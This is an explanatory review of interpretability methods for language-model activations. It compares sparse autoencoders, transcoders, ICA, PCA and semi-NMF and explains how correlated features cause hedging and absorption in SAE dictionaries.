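In a slightly simplified version of the argument, latent 1 must return the same value whether feature 1 is active alone or together with feature 2, so w₂ must add nothing to the latent's readout. The same is true of every other feature, so the latent's readout vector u₁ must be perpendicular to all feature directions except w₁. If every latent had such a vector, the feature directions would be linearly independent, which is impossible when features outnumber dimensions.

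In the example, only the zero vector is perpendicular to both w₂ and w₃. Positive biases reduce the error but introduce another. With u_k = ⅔w_k and b_k = ⅓, the SAE still recovers single features correctly and returns (⅔, ⅔, 0) for the pair, but all three latents fire at ⅓ when no feature is active.

The theorem concerns exact values for every possible combination. O'Neill and colleagues point out that it is compatible with earlier proofs that one-pass encoders usually succeed on random sparse data. The theorem also doesn't prevent an SAE from identifying which features are active, as the SAE in the example did for the pair.

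O'Neill and colleagues compared sparse coding with an SAE on simulated data, with 16 independent features in 8 dimensions and 3 active at a time. When each method learned both the dictionary and the codes, the correlation between estimated and true feature values was over 10% higher for sparse coding than for the SAE. Sparse coding still did better when feature frequencies varied widely, but by a smaller margin. The simulation drew feature values from a normal distribution, so about half were negative. A ReLU latent can't represent a negative value, which may explain part of the difference.

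They also trained three kinds of encoder, each with 16,896 latents, on 406 million tokens of activations from GPT-2 Small. One was an MLP with one extra hidden layer. They scored interpretability by having one copy of GPT-4o describe what makes a latent fire and another use that description to predict whether the latent would fire on new examples.

| Encoder | Normalised squared error | Average active latents | Dead latents | Median interpretability score |
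|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-pass SAE | 0.061 | 36 | 11% | About 0.6 |
| MLP | 0.055 | 31 | 22% | 0.83 |
| Sparse coding | 0.070 | 19 | None | About 0.6 |

The MLP encoder was more accurate with fewer active latents, and its latents were easier to describe. The result for sparse coding is weaker evidence about the method, because O'Neill and colleagues had not optimised their implementation for this scale. They also did not test TopK or JumpReLU.

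Some researchers prefer a simple encoder for a different reason. Bricken and colleagues (2023) were concerned that a more powerful one might extract features that the network can't use, because the network's next layer also reads them with only a linear map and a simple nonlinearity. O'Neill and colleagues think this restricts the encoder too much, since many rounds of computation produce the activations. Shi and colleagues note that the researchers who later took up the argument for simple encoders left it to be tested empirically.

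Matching-pursuit SAEs, which have no separate encoder, provide some counterevidence. They find the direction with the largest inner product with h, subtract its contribution, and repeat the search on the remainder. If the search selects the same direction again, its coefficients add up. For the difficult pair in the example, the latents are (½, ¾, 0) after two steps and (0.88, 0.94, 0) after four, approaching the correct (1, 1, 0).

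In *SynthSAEBench*, matching pursuit gave the best reconstructions but matched the true features poorly. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso reduced the number of dimensions, so that features overlapped more, matching pursuit's explained variance rose but its latents became worse. They conclude that its more flexible search uses chance overlaps between directions to improve the reconstruction.

These results may be compatible with O'Neill and colleagues' simulations, in which the features were independent. The matching-pursuit SAEs had only one latent for every four features, so a flexible search could combine the available directions to approximate missing ones. Whether a better encoder helps may therefore depend on the size of the dictionary and how correlated the features are.

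### When training can identify the dictionary

Even a perfect encoder would not guarantee the right dictionary, because the L1 penalty can favour combinations of features, as it does in sparse coding. In the three-direction example, the L1 penalty identified the features because only one was active at a time. If the features always occurred in pairs, the hidden vectors would be −w₁, −w₂ and −w₃. A dictionary of these directions would need only one active latent per input, compared with two for the true dictionary, so the SAE would learn a latent for each pair and none for the individual features.

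If a share q of inputs has one active feature and the rest have two, the latents sum to an average of 2 − q with the true dictionary and 1 + q with the dictionary of pairs. The true dictionary has the lower penalty only if q is above ½.

Published guarantees also depend on how the activations are generated. Shi and colleagues cite Chen and colleagues (2025), who proved that a variant of the SAE recovers the features if the activations follow a particular statistical model. Cui and colleagues (2025) derived exact solutions for SAEs in certain settings and found that these solutions match the true features only under strict conditions on sparsity. Tang and colleagues (2026) showed that the objectives of SAEs and related methods can have several solutions, some of which contain dead latents or fail to represent general features properly.

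An SAE normally receives only a fixed collection of activations, so it has less information than an observer who can choose the inputs. Shi and colleagues describe a method by Liu (2026) that recovers more directions than there are dimensions by querying a function and observing its noisy outputs. The method assumes the function is a sum of terms that each depend on one direction.

Nobody can check these assumptions directly in a trained language model, because that would require knowing its features. Researchers also choose the number of latents, so it is not an estimate of the number of features. "Gemma Scope", which describes a public collection of SAEs, says that many of the collection's latents probably overlap and warns that training 30 million latents would not establish that a model has 30 million features.

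### Transcoders

A transcoder applies the same method to the computation of an MLP sublayer. Its encoder reads the sublayer's input, and its decoder predicts the sublayer's output instead of reconstructing the input. This makes it easier to trace how one latent affects another in a later layer. The direct contribution of latent i to the readout of a later latent j is z_i(D_i·u_j), where the inner product depends only on the weights. Between two SAEs, the same path would pass through the nonlinear MLP, so its strength would change with the input. The calculation treats the model's attention patterns as fixed and describes the original model only as well as the transcoder approximates it. Shi and colleagues report conflicting evidence on accuracy. Dunefsky and colleagues (2024) found that transcoders matched or outperformed SAEs in GPT-2 and two Pythia models, while the Gemma Scope team found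 them worse in all six layers it compared.

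## PCA, ICA and NMF applied to network activations

PCA, ICA and NMF can also estimate features from a network's activations. They are older than sparse autoencoders (SAEs) and need less computation, and researchers have applied them to the same kinds of layers. SAEs clearly did better in the first comparisons. Later work has narrowed the gap, mainly for small sets of directions, by fitting ICA more carefully and by using a version of NMF that accepts negative activations.

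### The first comparisons

In 2023, Cunningham and colleagues compared SAEs with PCA, ICA, individual neurons and random directions. SAE designs and methods of fitting ICA have changed since, so the results are now mostly of historical interest. They tested 150 directions from each method in the residual stream of Pythia-70M. The scoring resembled that of O'Neill and colleagues. GPT-4 described each direction from five text fragments that activated it strongly, and GPT-3.5 used the description to predict the activations on five other strongly activating fragments and five random ones. The interpretability score was the correlation between predicted and actual activations.

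SAE latents scored far higher than the alternatives in the early layers, but the advantage shrank with depth. In layer 4 the SAE was about level with ICA, the best of the alternatives, and in the final layer it was hardly better than the other methods.

Cunningham and colleagues explained ICA's second place by arguing that the combined interference from many features should be roughly Gaussian, so a direction that matches a sparse feature should stand out by its heavy tails. In their data, however, interpretability scores correlated only weakly with kurtosis, a measure of how heavy the tails are. The paper gives the correlation as both 0.15 and 0.24.

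They also checked whether the SAE did better only because its latents fire less often. A PCA or ICA direction is active on half of the space, whereas an SAE latent with a negative bias is active only when its readout exceeds some threshold. When they let only the K strongest PCA or ICA components fire on each input, with K set to the average number of active SAE latents, the SAE's lead shrank only slightly.

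A further test edited the activations of a larger model, Pythia-410M, as it completed sentences such as "Alice gave a snack to", where an earlier sentence had mentioned Alice and Bob. The edits gave some of the SAE latents or principal components the values they had in a sentence with another name in place of Bob's. Editing fewer SAE latents than principal components brought the model's predictions equally close to those for the other sentence. This test did not include ICA.

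In *The Knowledge Microscope*, Chen, Cao and colleagues (2025) found a similar ranking for the MLP activations of Gemma 2 on a fact-recall task. For each fact, they set the most active directions to zero and measured the relative fall in the probability of the correct answer. In the 9-billion-parameter model, removing SAE latents lowered this probability by about 78%, roughly 1.3 times the effect of removing ICA components, again the strongest alternative. The SAE's interpretability score was about 0.64, roughly twice that of ICA.

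The difference in interpretability is the clearer result. The selection rule kept every direction whose activation was above a certain fraction of the highest, so the methods may have removed different numbers of directions. The procedure also replaced the activation with a reconstruction, and errors in an SAE's reconstruction may lower the probability of the answer on their own.

### Fitting ICA to language models

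Liu and Han argue that earlier studies underrated ICA because they fitted it with standard software that works badly on language models. They cite the 2023 comparison as an example. Because ICA converged slowly, that study fitted it to about 4 million activations, fewer than many of its SAEs were trained on.

A few tokens have much longer activation vectors than the rest. An activation 100 times as long as usual contributes as much to the covariance matrix as 10,000 ordinary ones, so a handful of them can distort the whitening step. Liu and Han therefore divide each activation by its length, a step they call row normalisation, before centring and whitening. This discards any information in the length.

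FastICA's usual stopping rule also causes difficulty, because it requires every component to change by less than a threshold, here 0.0001, from one iteration to the next. A few oscillating components can therefore make the whole layer fail to converge. Liu and Han accept a layer if 95% of its components meet the threshold, and mark the others as unstable. They start with the full width and, if the layer still fails, halve the number of components and try again, down to a minimum of 16.

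The table shows how many of GPT-2 Small's 12 layers passed before any reduction in the number of components.

| Activations per layer | Raw, usual rule | Normalised, usual rule | Raw, 95% rule | Normalised, 95% rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 2 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| 100,000 | 7 | 7 | 9 | 9 |
| 1,000,000 | 2 | 8 | 6 | 10 |

With a million activations, the two changes together raised the number of accepted layers from 2 to 10 and cut the total number of iterations by 21.5%. With 100,000 activations, however, normalisation made no difference to the number of accepted layers. Convergence shows only that the algorithm has settled, so the components need separate tests.

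Liu and Han fitted ICA to one million activations from each layer of GPT-2 Small, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 3.5 2B Base. In all three models, the resulting components had higher kurtosis than the decoder directions of public SAEs, which had much higher kurtosis than random directions. SAE training does not maximise kurtosis, so the high kurtosis of the SAE directions supports the idea that sparse features leave heavy tails in the activations. But Liu and Han did not repeat the 2023 comparison on Pythia with their own procedure, so poor fitting remains a plausible but unconfirmed reason for ICA's lower scores there.

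### What the components respond to

Liu and Han drew 50 components at random from each model, and expert annotators described the side of each (positive or negative) with the strongest activation. They labelled 127 of the 150 components with high confidence, 8 with medium and 7 with low. They found no reliable description for the remaining 8.

The annotators tested their descriptions with pairs of similar sentences. One component in layer 10 of GPT-2 seemed to respond to the language of video games. It scored 21.5 on a sentence that began "Don't fight before dragon unless our jungler has Smite up", but 0.2 on a matching sentence about leaving before dinner. A second expert then tested all 127 high-confidence labels with new sentences and found support for 121 of them and partial support for the other 6.

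The second expert had seen the original labels, so this check was not fully independent. The audit is good evidence that people can describe most ICA components, but it covered only those components, so it doesn't show that they are easier to describe than SAE latents.

About a third of the sampled components responded mainly to particular words. To measure how much context a component needs, Liu and Han cut tokens from the start of the text and found the fewest remaining tokens that kept the component among the 15 strongest, with the same sign. In early layers, the current token was usually enough. Later layers had more components that needed several preceding tokens, and the components that needed the most context were often most common in the middle layers.

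Components with higher kurtosis tended to need less context, with rank correlations between −0.41 and −0.50 in the three models. This may partly explain why earlier automatic scoring methods gave higher scores to directions with heavy tails. A direction that responds to one word is easier to describe from a few examples than one that depends on a whole paragraph. High scores can therefore reflect the simplicity of a feature as well as the quality of the method that found it.

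A single activation usually contains several components. Liu and Han examined GPT-2's activation for "bank" in the phrase "first a bank with counters", from a passage about a woman who visits a bank and later sits on a river bank. The strongest components in layer 6 included one for finance, one for buildings and places, and one for words that follow "a". We would expect this from the weighted sum h = Wf, since the same word has a meaning, a grammatical position and a topic.

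### Predicting and changing text categories

Liu and Han also tested ICA with two measures from *SAEBench*. The first, sparse probing, measures how well a few directions can identify a category of text, such as world news. It averages each direction's activations over an article, selects the k directions whose averages differ most between the category and other articles, and trains a linear classifier on those k. Because SAE latents can't be negative, Liu and Han split each ICA or PCA component into a positive and a negative side to treat the methods alike.

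ICA performed about as well as public SAEs and better than PCA across eight datasets and two layers of each model. PCA and ICA start from the same whitened data, so the advantage over PCA comes from ICA's rotation. In one layer of Gemma, ICA also did better than Matryoshka SAEs restricted to small dictionaries.

The second measure, targeted probe perturbation, zeroes the activations along the N directions most associated with a category, then checks whether a classifier for that category loses accuracy while classifiers for other categories do not. ICA did better than public SAEs when N was small or moderate, but SAEs caught up and sometimes did better when N was larger. ICA has far fewer components, so removing the same number takes away a larger share of the activation and is more likely to affect other categories.

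Chen and colleagues instead found a clear advantage for SAEs, but they tested individual facts in MLP sublayers rather than broad text categories in the residual stream. A broad category may depend on a few strong directions, which suits ICA, while a single fact may need a more specific direction than a small basis can provide. Nobody has tested this explanation by running both tasks on the same fits. Liu and Han also warn against relying on targeted perturbation alone, because its results can depend on the benchmark's settings.

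### Overlap with sparse autoencoders, and the limit on directions

For each ICA component, Liu and Han found the SAE decoder direction with the highest absolute cosine similarity. The table gives the lowest, middle and highest values among the components the annotators examined.

| Model | Lowest | Middle | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.10 | 0.44 | 0.75 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.09 | 0.43 | 0.73 |
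| Qwen 3.5 2B Base | 0.08 | 0.42 | 0.68 |

The closest of 16,000 random directions in the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma's residual stream would typically have a cosine of about 0.09 with any given direction by chance. The weakest matches are therefore no better than chance, but the middle ones are far above it. In the weakest examples, the matching SAE latent also did not fire on the text that most activated the ICA component, while in the other examples it did.

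ICA and SAEs therefore find related but different directions. These directions also differ in how their activity spreads over a sentence. In a sentence about a bank, GPT-2's ICA components for finance stayed active across "bank", "deposit", "check", "withdraw" and "cash", while most SAE latents peaked at one word or a short phrase.

Better fitting doesn't remove the limit on the number of directions ICA can return. In the previous section's example, three feature directions lie 120° apart in a plane. If exactly one feature is active at a time, the readout along any unit vector has an average square of ½ and an average fourth power of ⅜. The excess kurtosis is then −1.5 in every direction, so kurtosis can't distinguish the feature directions from any others. A different measure of non-Gaussianity might distinguish them, but ICA would still return only two directions for three features.

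Treating the two sides of a component separately at most doubles the number of features that ICA can separate, and works best when features come in opposite pairs. For example, on the neuron that stores two rare features as h = f₁ − f₂, the positive side of the single component responds to one feature and the negative side to the other. Liu and Han suggest overcomplete versions of ICA as future work, and recommend the standard version as a first look at a layer rather than a replacement for SAEs.

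### Why signed activations need a different NMF

NMF requires non-negative data. The outputs of ReLU layers meet this condition, which is one reason Collins and colleagues (2018) and later researchers could apply NMF to vision networks. *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups* (Shafran, Geiger and Geva, 2025) lists several studies, including work by Fel and colleagues (2023), in which NMF isolated meaningful parts of images.

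The residual stream of a language model contains both positive and negative numbers, but NMF can only produce non-negative ones. For example, the neuron that stores h = f₁ − f₂ outputs 1 for the first feature, −1 for the second and 0 when neither is present, so NMF would miss the second feature completely. Adding 1 to every activation changes these outputs to 2, 0 and 1, which are non-negative, but NMF would then describe the second feature as the absence of a direction that is present everywhere else. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, likewise warns that this kind of preprocessing may distort the structure of the activations.

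A more basic objection is that the residual stream, like word embeddings, usually has no privileged basis, so a constraint on the signs of individual entries has no clear meaning there.

Semi-NMF still requires the coefficients Z in the factorisation X ≈ ZD to be non-negative, but it allows the directions in D to have entries of either sign. With the directions 1 and −1, it can represent both features on the neuron above. *A Concept-Based Explainability Framework for Large Multimodal Models* (2024) uses semi-NMF for this reason. It also penalises the coefficients, since only a few concepts should be present in any one image. This makes the method the same as sparse coding with non-negative coefficients.

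Semi-NMF allows directions with negative entries, which makes the true directions harder to identify. Suppose the true directions for "December" and "Christmas" are (1, 0) and (0, 1). Semi-NMF can replace them with (1, −0.2) and (−0.2, 1) and still reconstruct every text's activations exactly with non-negative coefficients. Plain NMF doesn't allow these negative entries. Semi-NMF therefore needs another constraint, such as sparsity, to distinguish between the two pairs.

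### Semi-NMF on language-model neurons

Shafran and colleagues applied semi-NMF to the neurons inside MLP sublayers, where sparsity of the directions has a clear meaning: each direction should involve only a small group of neurons. Their algorithm alternates between two steps. It finds the directions by least squares, and then updates the coefficients by

Z ← Z × √( ([XDᵀ]₊ + Z[DDᵀ]₋) / ([XDᵀ]₋ + Z[DDᵀ]₊) )

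where all operations except the matrix products apply to each entry separately. The subscript + keeps the positive entries of a matrix and sets the rest to zero, and the subscript − does the same for the sizes of the negative entries. As in Lee and Seung's updates, the coefficients never become negative. They stop changing when XDᵀ = ZDDᵀ, the usual condition for a least-squares fit. During training, the algorithm also keeps only the largest 1% of entries in each direction (5% in GPT-2).

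Shafran and colleagues used a small training set of 200 sentences, written by a language model to illustrate 20 concepts. They learned between 100 and 400 directions per layer in GPT-2 Small, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, and compared them with public SAEs trained on MLP outputs. They also trained SAEs with 100 latents on the same 200 sentences.

In the first test, a language model described each direction and wrote sentences with and without the described concept. The detection score was the logarithm of the direction's average similarity to the sentences with the concept divided by its average similarity to those without it. More than three quarters of the semi-NMF directions had positive scores. In Llama, the average score fell from 2.99 in the first layer (a ratio of about 20) to 0.81 in layer 12 (a ratio of 2.2) and 0.48 in the last layer (a ratio of 1.6). Semi-NMF did about as well as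 the public SAEs and better than the small SAEs.

The second test added each direction to the model's activations while the model continued the words "I think that". A language model rated how well the text expressed the concept and how fluent it was, and the final score combined the two ratings into a number from 0 to 2. Semi-NMF scored higher than both kinds of SAE in every layer tested. It also often matched or exceeded difference-in-means, a supervised method that subtracts the average activation on neutral sentences from the average on sentences about the concept. The scores were still low. In Llama, they ranged from 0.10 in the first layer to 0.45 in layer 23.

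The comparison is biased towards semi-NMF in some respects. Its directions came from a small dataset with clear concepts, while the public SAE latents were a random sample from large dictionaries that also contain obscure features. The SAEs trained on the same small dataset avoid this problem, but their training was unstable, as one might expect with so few sentences. Shafran and colleagues left out PCA and ICA on the grounds that earlier work had found them weaker than SAEs in causal tests, but the 2023 study they cite had, of the two, causally tested only PCA.

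Semi-NMF gave similar average scores from three kinds of starting values, which suggests that its performance doesn't depend much on them. However, runs with the same average score can still find different directions.

#### Shared neurons for related features

Semi-NMF can represent related features with overlapping groups of neurons. Its seven weekday directions shared a core group, and each also had neurons of its own. Shafran and colleagues amplified the shared neurons and the day-specific neurons separately in GPT-2 Large and measured the change in the logits, the scores that the model converts into next-token probabilities.

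Amplifying the shared neurons raised the logits of all seven days of the week by 4.7 to 6.0. Amplifying the neurons specific to Sunday raised the logit for "Sunday" by 2.6 and lowered the other six by 0.4 to 2.0. The neurons specific to Thursday also raised the logit for "Wednesday" by 0.6, so the separation was imperfect.

PCA would also put what the weekdays have in common and what distinguishes them in separate components. Semi-NMF can instead give each weekday a direction that contains both, because its directions need not be perpendicular and its coefficients need not be uncorrelated.

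### What each method is good for

None of these studies compared all four methods on the same activations, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* notes that systematic large-scale comparisons of semi-NMF with SAEs remain limited. The results still suggest that the methods have different uses.

PCA did worse than ICA in all three comparisons that included both. It is still the right method for compressing a layer's activations and for measuring how many directions account for most of their variance, but its individual components are poor candidates for features.

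ICA is best suited to a quick survey of a layer. It needs about a million activations, whereas each SAE in the Gemma Scope collection was trained on between 4 and 16 billion tokens. It also looks promising for changing broad properties of a text by editing a few directions. It is a poor choice when the features of interest are strongly correlated, because it cannot produce strongly correlated outputs.

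Semi-NMF suits a narrow set of texts about known subjects, especially when the aim is to find which neurons work together. Its coefficients also show directly which tokens produced each direction. Nobody has shown that it works with thousands of directions, and Shafran and colleagues used fewer than 500 in their benchmarks.

SAEs outperformed ICA in early comparisons, but this is weaker evidence for SAEs than it first seemed. SAEs are still the most practical choice for finding many specific features, because their dictionaries can have many more features than the layer has dimensions.

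## How correlated features mislead sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) usually reaches its lowest loss by giving each feature its own latent when features are sparse and independent, but when features tend to occur together, it can often reach a lower loss by mixing them. How it mixes them depends on how many latents it has and how many can fire on one input.

Most of the examples below involve a parent feature and a child feature that is active only when the parent is. For example, "mentions a month" is the parent of "mentions December".

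### Hedging: one latent for two features

Suppose the month feature is present in 25% of texts and the December feature in a fifth of those, or 5% of all texts. Both have value 1 when present, and their directions are perpendicular unit vectors. The SAE has tied weights and only one latent, so it can't represent both features separately. In experiments with these frequencies, Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso found in *Feature Hedging* (2025) that the latent mixed in part of the December feature instead of representing only the month feature, which they call hedging.

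We can predict how much with a short calculation. With no bias and no sparsity penalty, the ReLU has no effect here, because the readout along any direction between the two features is never negative. The SAE is then a linear autoencoder with one hidden unit. Its best direction is the top eigenvector of the matrix of average products of the feature values, with rows (0.25, 0.05) and (0.05, 0.05). This eigenvector is proportional to (1, 0.24).

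| Text mentions | Share of texts | Squared error with (1, 0) | Squared error with (1, 0.24) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A month, but not December | 20% | 0 | 0.05 |
| December | 5% | 1 | 0.55 |
| Average over all texts | | 0.050 | 0.038 |

Mixing in some of the child slightly worsens the reconstruction of the other months but improves that of December by much more. A decoder bias would replace the matrix above with the covariance matrix, which changes the direction only slightly, to (1, 0.25). In the trained SAE, the child's component was about a quarter of the parent's in both the encoder and the decoder.

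The covariance also predicts the sign of the mixing in the other cases that Chanin and colleagues tested:

| Relation | Second feature present when the first is | Second feature present when the first is not | Part of the second feature in the latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 20% | 20% | None |
| Parent and child | 20% | 0% | Positive |
| Positively correlated | 20% | 10% | Positive, unless the L1 penalty was high |
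| Negatively correlated | 10% | 20% | Negative |

A stronger L1 penalty prevents hedging only in the third case. In that case, mixing makes the latent fire on texts that contain only the second feature, which increases the penalty. A latent for months that includes some of "December" doesn't fire on any additional texts, and neither does a latent with a negative component.

When Chanin and colleagues gave the SAE a second latent, it recovered both features whether they were positively or negatively correlated, even with a low penalty. Correlation therefore causes hedging only when the SAE has too few latents.

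### Measuring hedging in a language model

Since nobody knows the true features of a language model, Chanin and colleagues looked for hedging by adding latents to trained SAEs. If an old latent contains part of a missing feature, it should lose that part once the feature has its own latent.

They trained each SAE on 250 million tokens and made a copy with 64 extra latents. They then trained both versions on another 250 million tokens. For each original latent k, let δ_k be its decoder direction in the extended SAE minus its direction in the other version. The hedging degree is the average over the original latents of

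‖P_new δ_k‖ − ‖P_random δ_k‖

where P_new projects onto the space spanned by the 64 new directions and P_random onto the space spanned by 64 random ones. The second term subtracts the overlap expected by chance.

In SAEs for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with widths from 128 to 65,536 latents, the hedging degree fell as width increased but never reached zero. It was much higher at widths of 4,096 and below. BatchTopK SAEs had a higher hedging degree than SAEs with an L1 penalty, perhaps because the penalty discourages mixing between positively correlated features.

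The trend with width is more informative than the individual values, because the hedging degree depends on the number of added latents and counts any movement along the new directions, whether an old latent gains or loses part of a feature. In a separate test with a single added latent, the new latent fired on links to CSS files, which control the appearance of web pages. The old latent that lost the largest part of the new latent's direction responded to "rel", an HTML attribute that appears mainly in such links.

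### Absorption: a latent with gaps

Let w₁ be the direction for the parent feature, "mentions a month", and w₂ the direction for the child feature, "mentions December". An SAE with a latent for each feature can reconstruct both exactly. But this correct dictionary uses two latents for every text that mentions December, and another dictionary needs only one.

| | Correct dictionary | Cheaper dictionary |
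|---|---|---|
| Directions | w₁ and w₂ | w₁ and (w₁ + w₂)/√2 |
| Latents for another month | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Latents for December | (1, 1) | (0, 1.41) |
| Average number of active latents | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| Average sum of latents | 0.30 | 0.27 |

Both dictionaries reconstruct every text exactly, but the second has a lower penalty whether the penalty counts active latents or sums their values. Its first latent fires for every month except December. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) call this absorption, because the December latent has absorbed the month direction. They trained an SAE on features with these frequencies, plus two unrelated ones. It recovered all four features when they were independent, but learned the second kind of dictionary when one feature occurred only with another.

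A simple encoder can produce absorption. If the month latent's encoder direction is w₁ − w₂, its readout is 0 for December and 1 for every other month. Absorption therefore gives the parent latent's encoder a negative component of the child feature and leaves its decoder direction correct, whereas hedging adds a positive component of the child feature to both the encoder and the decoder.

A better encoder would not solve the problem. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) studies an ideal version of the method, with an L1 penalty and the best possible coefficients, and proves that in an optimal dictionary, no latent fires only when another does. For two perpendicular directions, optimality requires that while either latent is off, the other is sometimes above its average and sometimes below it. The correct dictionary fails this test because the December feature is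 always 0 when the month feature is absent. "December" and "Christmas" pass it despite their correlation, because each sometimes occurs without the other. This fits the finding that SAEs with enough latents recovered features that were merely correlated. A dictionary that passes the test may still not be optimal.

#### Absorption in language models

Chanin and colleagues looked for absorption in real SAEs using a property that is easy to check, the first letter of a word. They trained linear classifiers to identify the letter from Gemma 2 2B's activations, compared them with individual latents from the public Gemma Scope SAEs, and found that no SAE performed as well as the classifiers.

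In one SAE for layer 3, a latent seemed to represent "starts with S", with an F1 score of 0.81. It did not fire on "short", although the classifier and the model both recognised the word's first letter. A latent that responds to variants of "short" fired instead. Its direction had about a fifth of the first latent's similarity to the classifier's direction, but its activation was about five times as strong, so it contributed a similar amount of "starts with S" to the activations.

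Setting this latent to zero lowered the model's preference for the correct letter far more than zeroing any other latent did. After Chanin and colleagues removed the classifier's direction from the latent, zeroing the latent no longer had a significant effect. This is good evidence that the model was using the absorbed component. They found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones.

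Absorption differs from feature splitting, in which a wider SAE divides a general feature into narrower ones. For example, one SAE had separate latents for words starting with lowercase "l" and uppercase "L". This does little harm, since the two together identify the letter. Absorption is harder to notice because the examples that activate a latent most strongly all fit its description and don't include the cases it misses.

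*A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) disputes that an absorbing latent represents a child of the parent feature. Among 7,067 absorbing latents in 31 SAEs, none lay inside its parent latent. This is weak evidence, because an absorbing latent by definition fires on tokens that its parent misses. Stronger evidence comes from a latent that absorbed "starts with s" but fired on 4,379 tokens, of which only 56% started with that letter. In real SAEs, then, absorption can also occur between features that only partly overlap. The months example explains why absorption can lower the loss, but not exactly which tokens a latent will miss.

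#### When the children disappear instead

A strong penalty can have the opposite effect, so that one general latent replaces several specific ones. Zhang (2026), in *HiPACE*, also calls this absorption. Suppose k children of the same parent are active, and each has a component of length α that the others lack. Using a latent for each child reconstructs the activation exactly and costs λk, where λ is the penalty per active latent. Using one shared latent costs λ plus a squared error of α²k. The shared latent is therefore cheaper when

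λ > α²k/(k − 1)

With α = 0.5, the threshold is 0.5 for two active children and 0.28 for ten. Zhang tested whether SAEs for the small model Pythia-160m follow the ordering this formula predicts, using families of related words such as "fruit" and the names of particular fruits. For families held out for the final test, the partial correlations were −0.61 in layer 6 and −0.91 in layer 11, well outside the range for randomly assembled families.

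### Dictionary width and Matryoshka training

Making an SAE wider reduces hedging but tends to increase absorption. When an SAE has no latent for "December", its month latent includes part of the December feature. A wider SAE may have a December latent, which can activate on "December" in place of the month latent. A researcher therefore can't remove both problems just by changing the width.

Matryoshka SAEs reduce absorption because their first few latents must also reconstruct the input without the rest. If the month latent is among the first few but the December latent is not, the month latent has to fire for December too, or the early reconstruction will be poor. But those first few latents form a narrow SAE, so they hedge, which means that a single latent mixes components of correlated features.

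Chanin and colleagues tried to balance the two effects by weighting the early reconstruction by β in the loss. Their example had one parent feature, present 25% of the time, and three children, each present in 15% of those cases. The parent latent's encoder contained negative components of the children when β was 0, the sign of absorption, and positive components when β was very large. At about β = 0.25, these effects nearly cancelled and the SAE recovered the features almost perfectly.

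The balance depends on how common each child is. When three children appeared in 2%, 20% and 50% of the cases where the parent was present, no single β worked for all of them. The best compromise, β = 0.17, left slight absorption of the rarest child and slight hedging with the most common one.

Chanin and colleagues also trained SAEs with five nested levels on Gemma 2 2B, giving each level a fixed multiple of the next level's weight. A multiple of about 0.75 did better than either a standard SAE or an ordinary Matryoshka SAE on sparse probing, feature splitting and targeted probe perturbation. Another test, which removes misleading associations from a classifier, favoured higher multiples, although it should measure much the same thing as targeted probe perturbation. They could not explain the disagreement, so the case for balancing is promising but not settled.

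### Too few active latents

An SAE can also mix features when it has a latent for each one but can activate too few latents at a time. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) shows that this happens when L0, the average number of active latents, is lower than the number of active features.

Suppose two perpendicular features are active with value 1, but only one latent may fire. If that latent represents the first feature exactly, the squared error is 1. Turning its direction slightly towards the second feature, to (1, 0.1), reduces the error to 0.80. On inputs where only the first feature is active, the same change raises the error from 0 to 0.01. For a small turn ε, the decrease in error is proportional to ε and the increase to ε², so some mixing always reduces the average error if the two features are ever active together under these conditions.

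Chanin and Garriga-Alonso proved a general version of this argument for SAEs with tied weights, TopK activation and no biases. If some inputs have more active features than the SAE is allowed to use, the correct dictionary is not even a local minimum of the reconstruction error. The proof implies positive mixing between any two features that occur together in such inputs. But in their experiments, uncorrelated features did not mix, and negatively correlated ones mixed with a negative sign. A likely reason is that a bias can represent the average value of a missing feature, so the SAE can reduce the remaining error only by using that feature's correlation with the others.

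One of these experiments used five features, each active 40% of the time, with the first correlated with the other four. An SAE with an L0 of 2, the average number of features active at once, recovered all five. When the L0 was 1.8, the latents for the other four features each included part of the first, even though training had started from the correct dictionary.

A larger experiment used 50 features, of which 11 were active on average. At an L0 of 5, the trained SAE had a squared error of 2.73, while an SAE built from the true features had 4.88. Researchers often compare SAEs by reconstruction error at a given L0, which in this case would lead them to choose the wrong dictionary.

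Setting L0 too high also led to mixing, but many latents remained correct. When L0 started too high, at 20, and fell to 11 during training, the SAE recovered the features. When it started too low, at 2, and rose to 11, many latents remained wrong.

#### Choosing L0 for a language model

The correct L0 for a language model is unknown. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest looking at the average absolute cosine similarity between pairs of decoder directions. If many latents contain part of the same feature, their directions become more alike. For example, two otherwise perpendicular directions have a cosine similarity of 0.09 if each has a component of 0.3 along a shared feature. In the experiment with 50 features, the average similarity was lowest at the true L0.

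For Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, the similarity rose sharply when L0 fell below about 200, and sparse probing worked best near the same point. The estimated right L0 for layer 12 of Gemma is between 200 and 250, but most of the public SAEs surveyed have an L0 below 100.

They recommend the measure mainly for ruling out values that are too low, because some of the curves are nearly flat over a wide range. The model itself can also place related features in similar directions, as the networks of Prieto and colleagues did, so low similarity isn't always a sign of a better dictionary. The agreement with sparse probing makes the estimate more convincing than the cosines alone would.

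The right L0 also depends on the width. With 25 latents for the 50 features, the best L0 fell from 11 to about 7.6, the average number of active features among the 25 most common. The latents still hedged at that L0 because the other 25 features had no latents of their own.

### Learning combinations instead of features

Absorption requires a child feature that seldom or never occurs without its parent, but sparsity can also favour combining features that have no such relation. Chanin and colleagues cite Till (2024), who argued that an SAE might create a latent for "red triangle" as well as those for "red" and "triangle".

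Suppose a two-dimensional layer represents "red" and "blue" in opposite directions along the horizontal axis, and "triangle" and "circle" in opposite directions along the vertical axis. Every input has one colour and one shape, chosen independently, and both have strength A. If the SAE has a latent for each feature, two latents are active on each input, and their activations add up to 2A. If it has latents along the diagonals instead, such as one for "red triangle", a single latent with activation 1.41A can reconstruct the input. SAEs trained on data like this tend to learn the diagonals.

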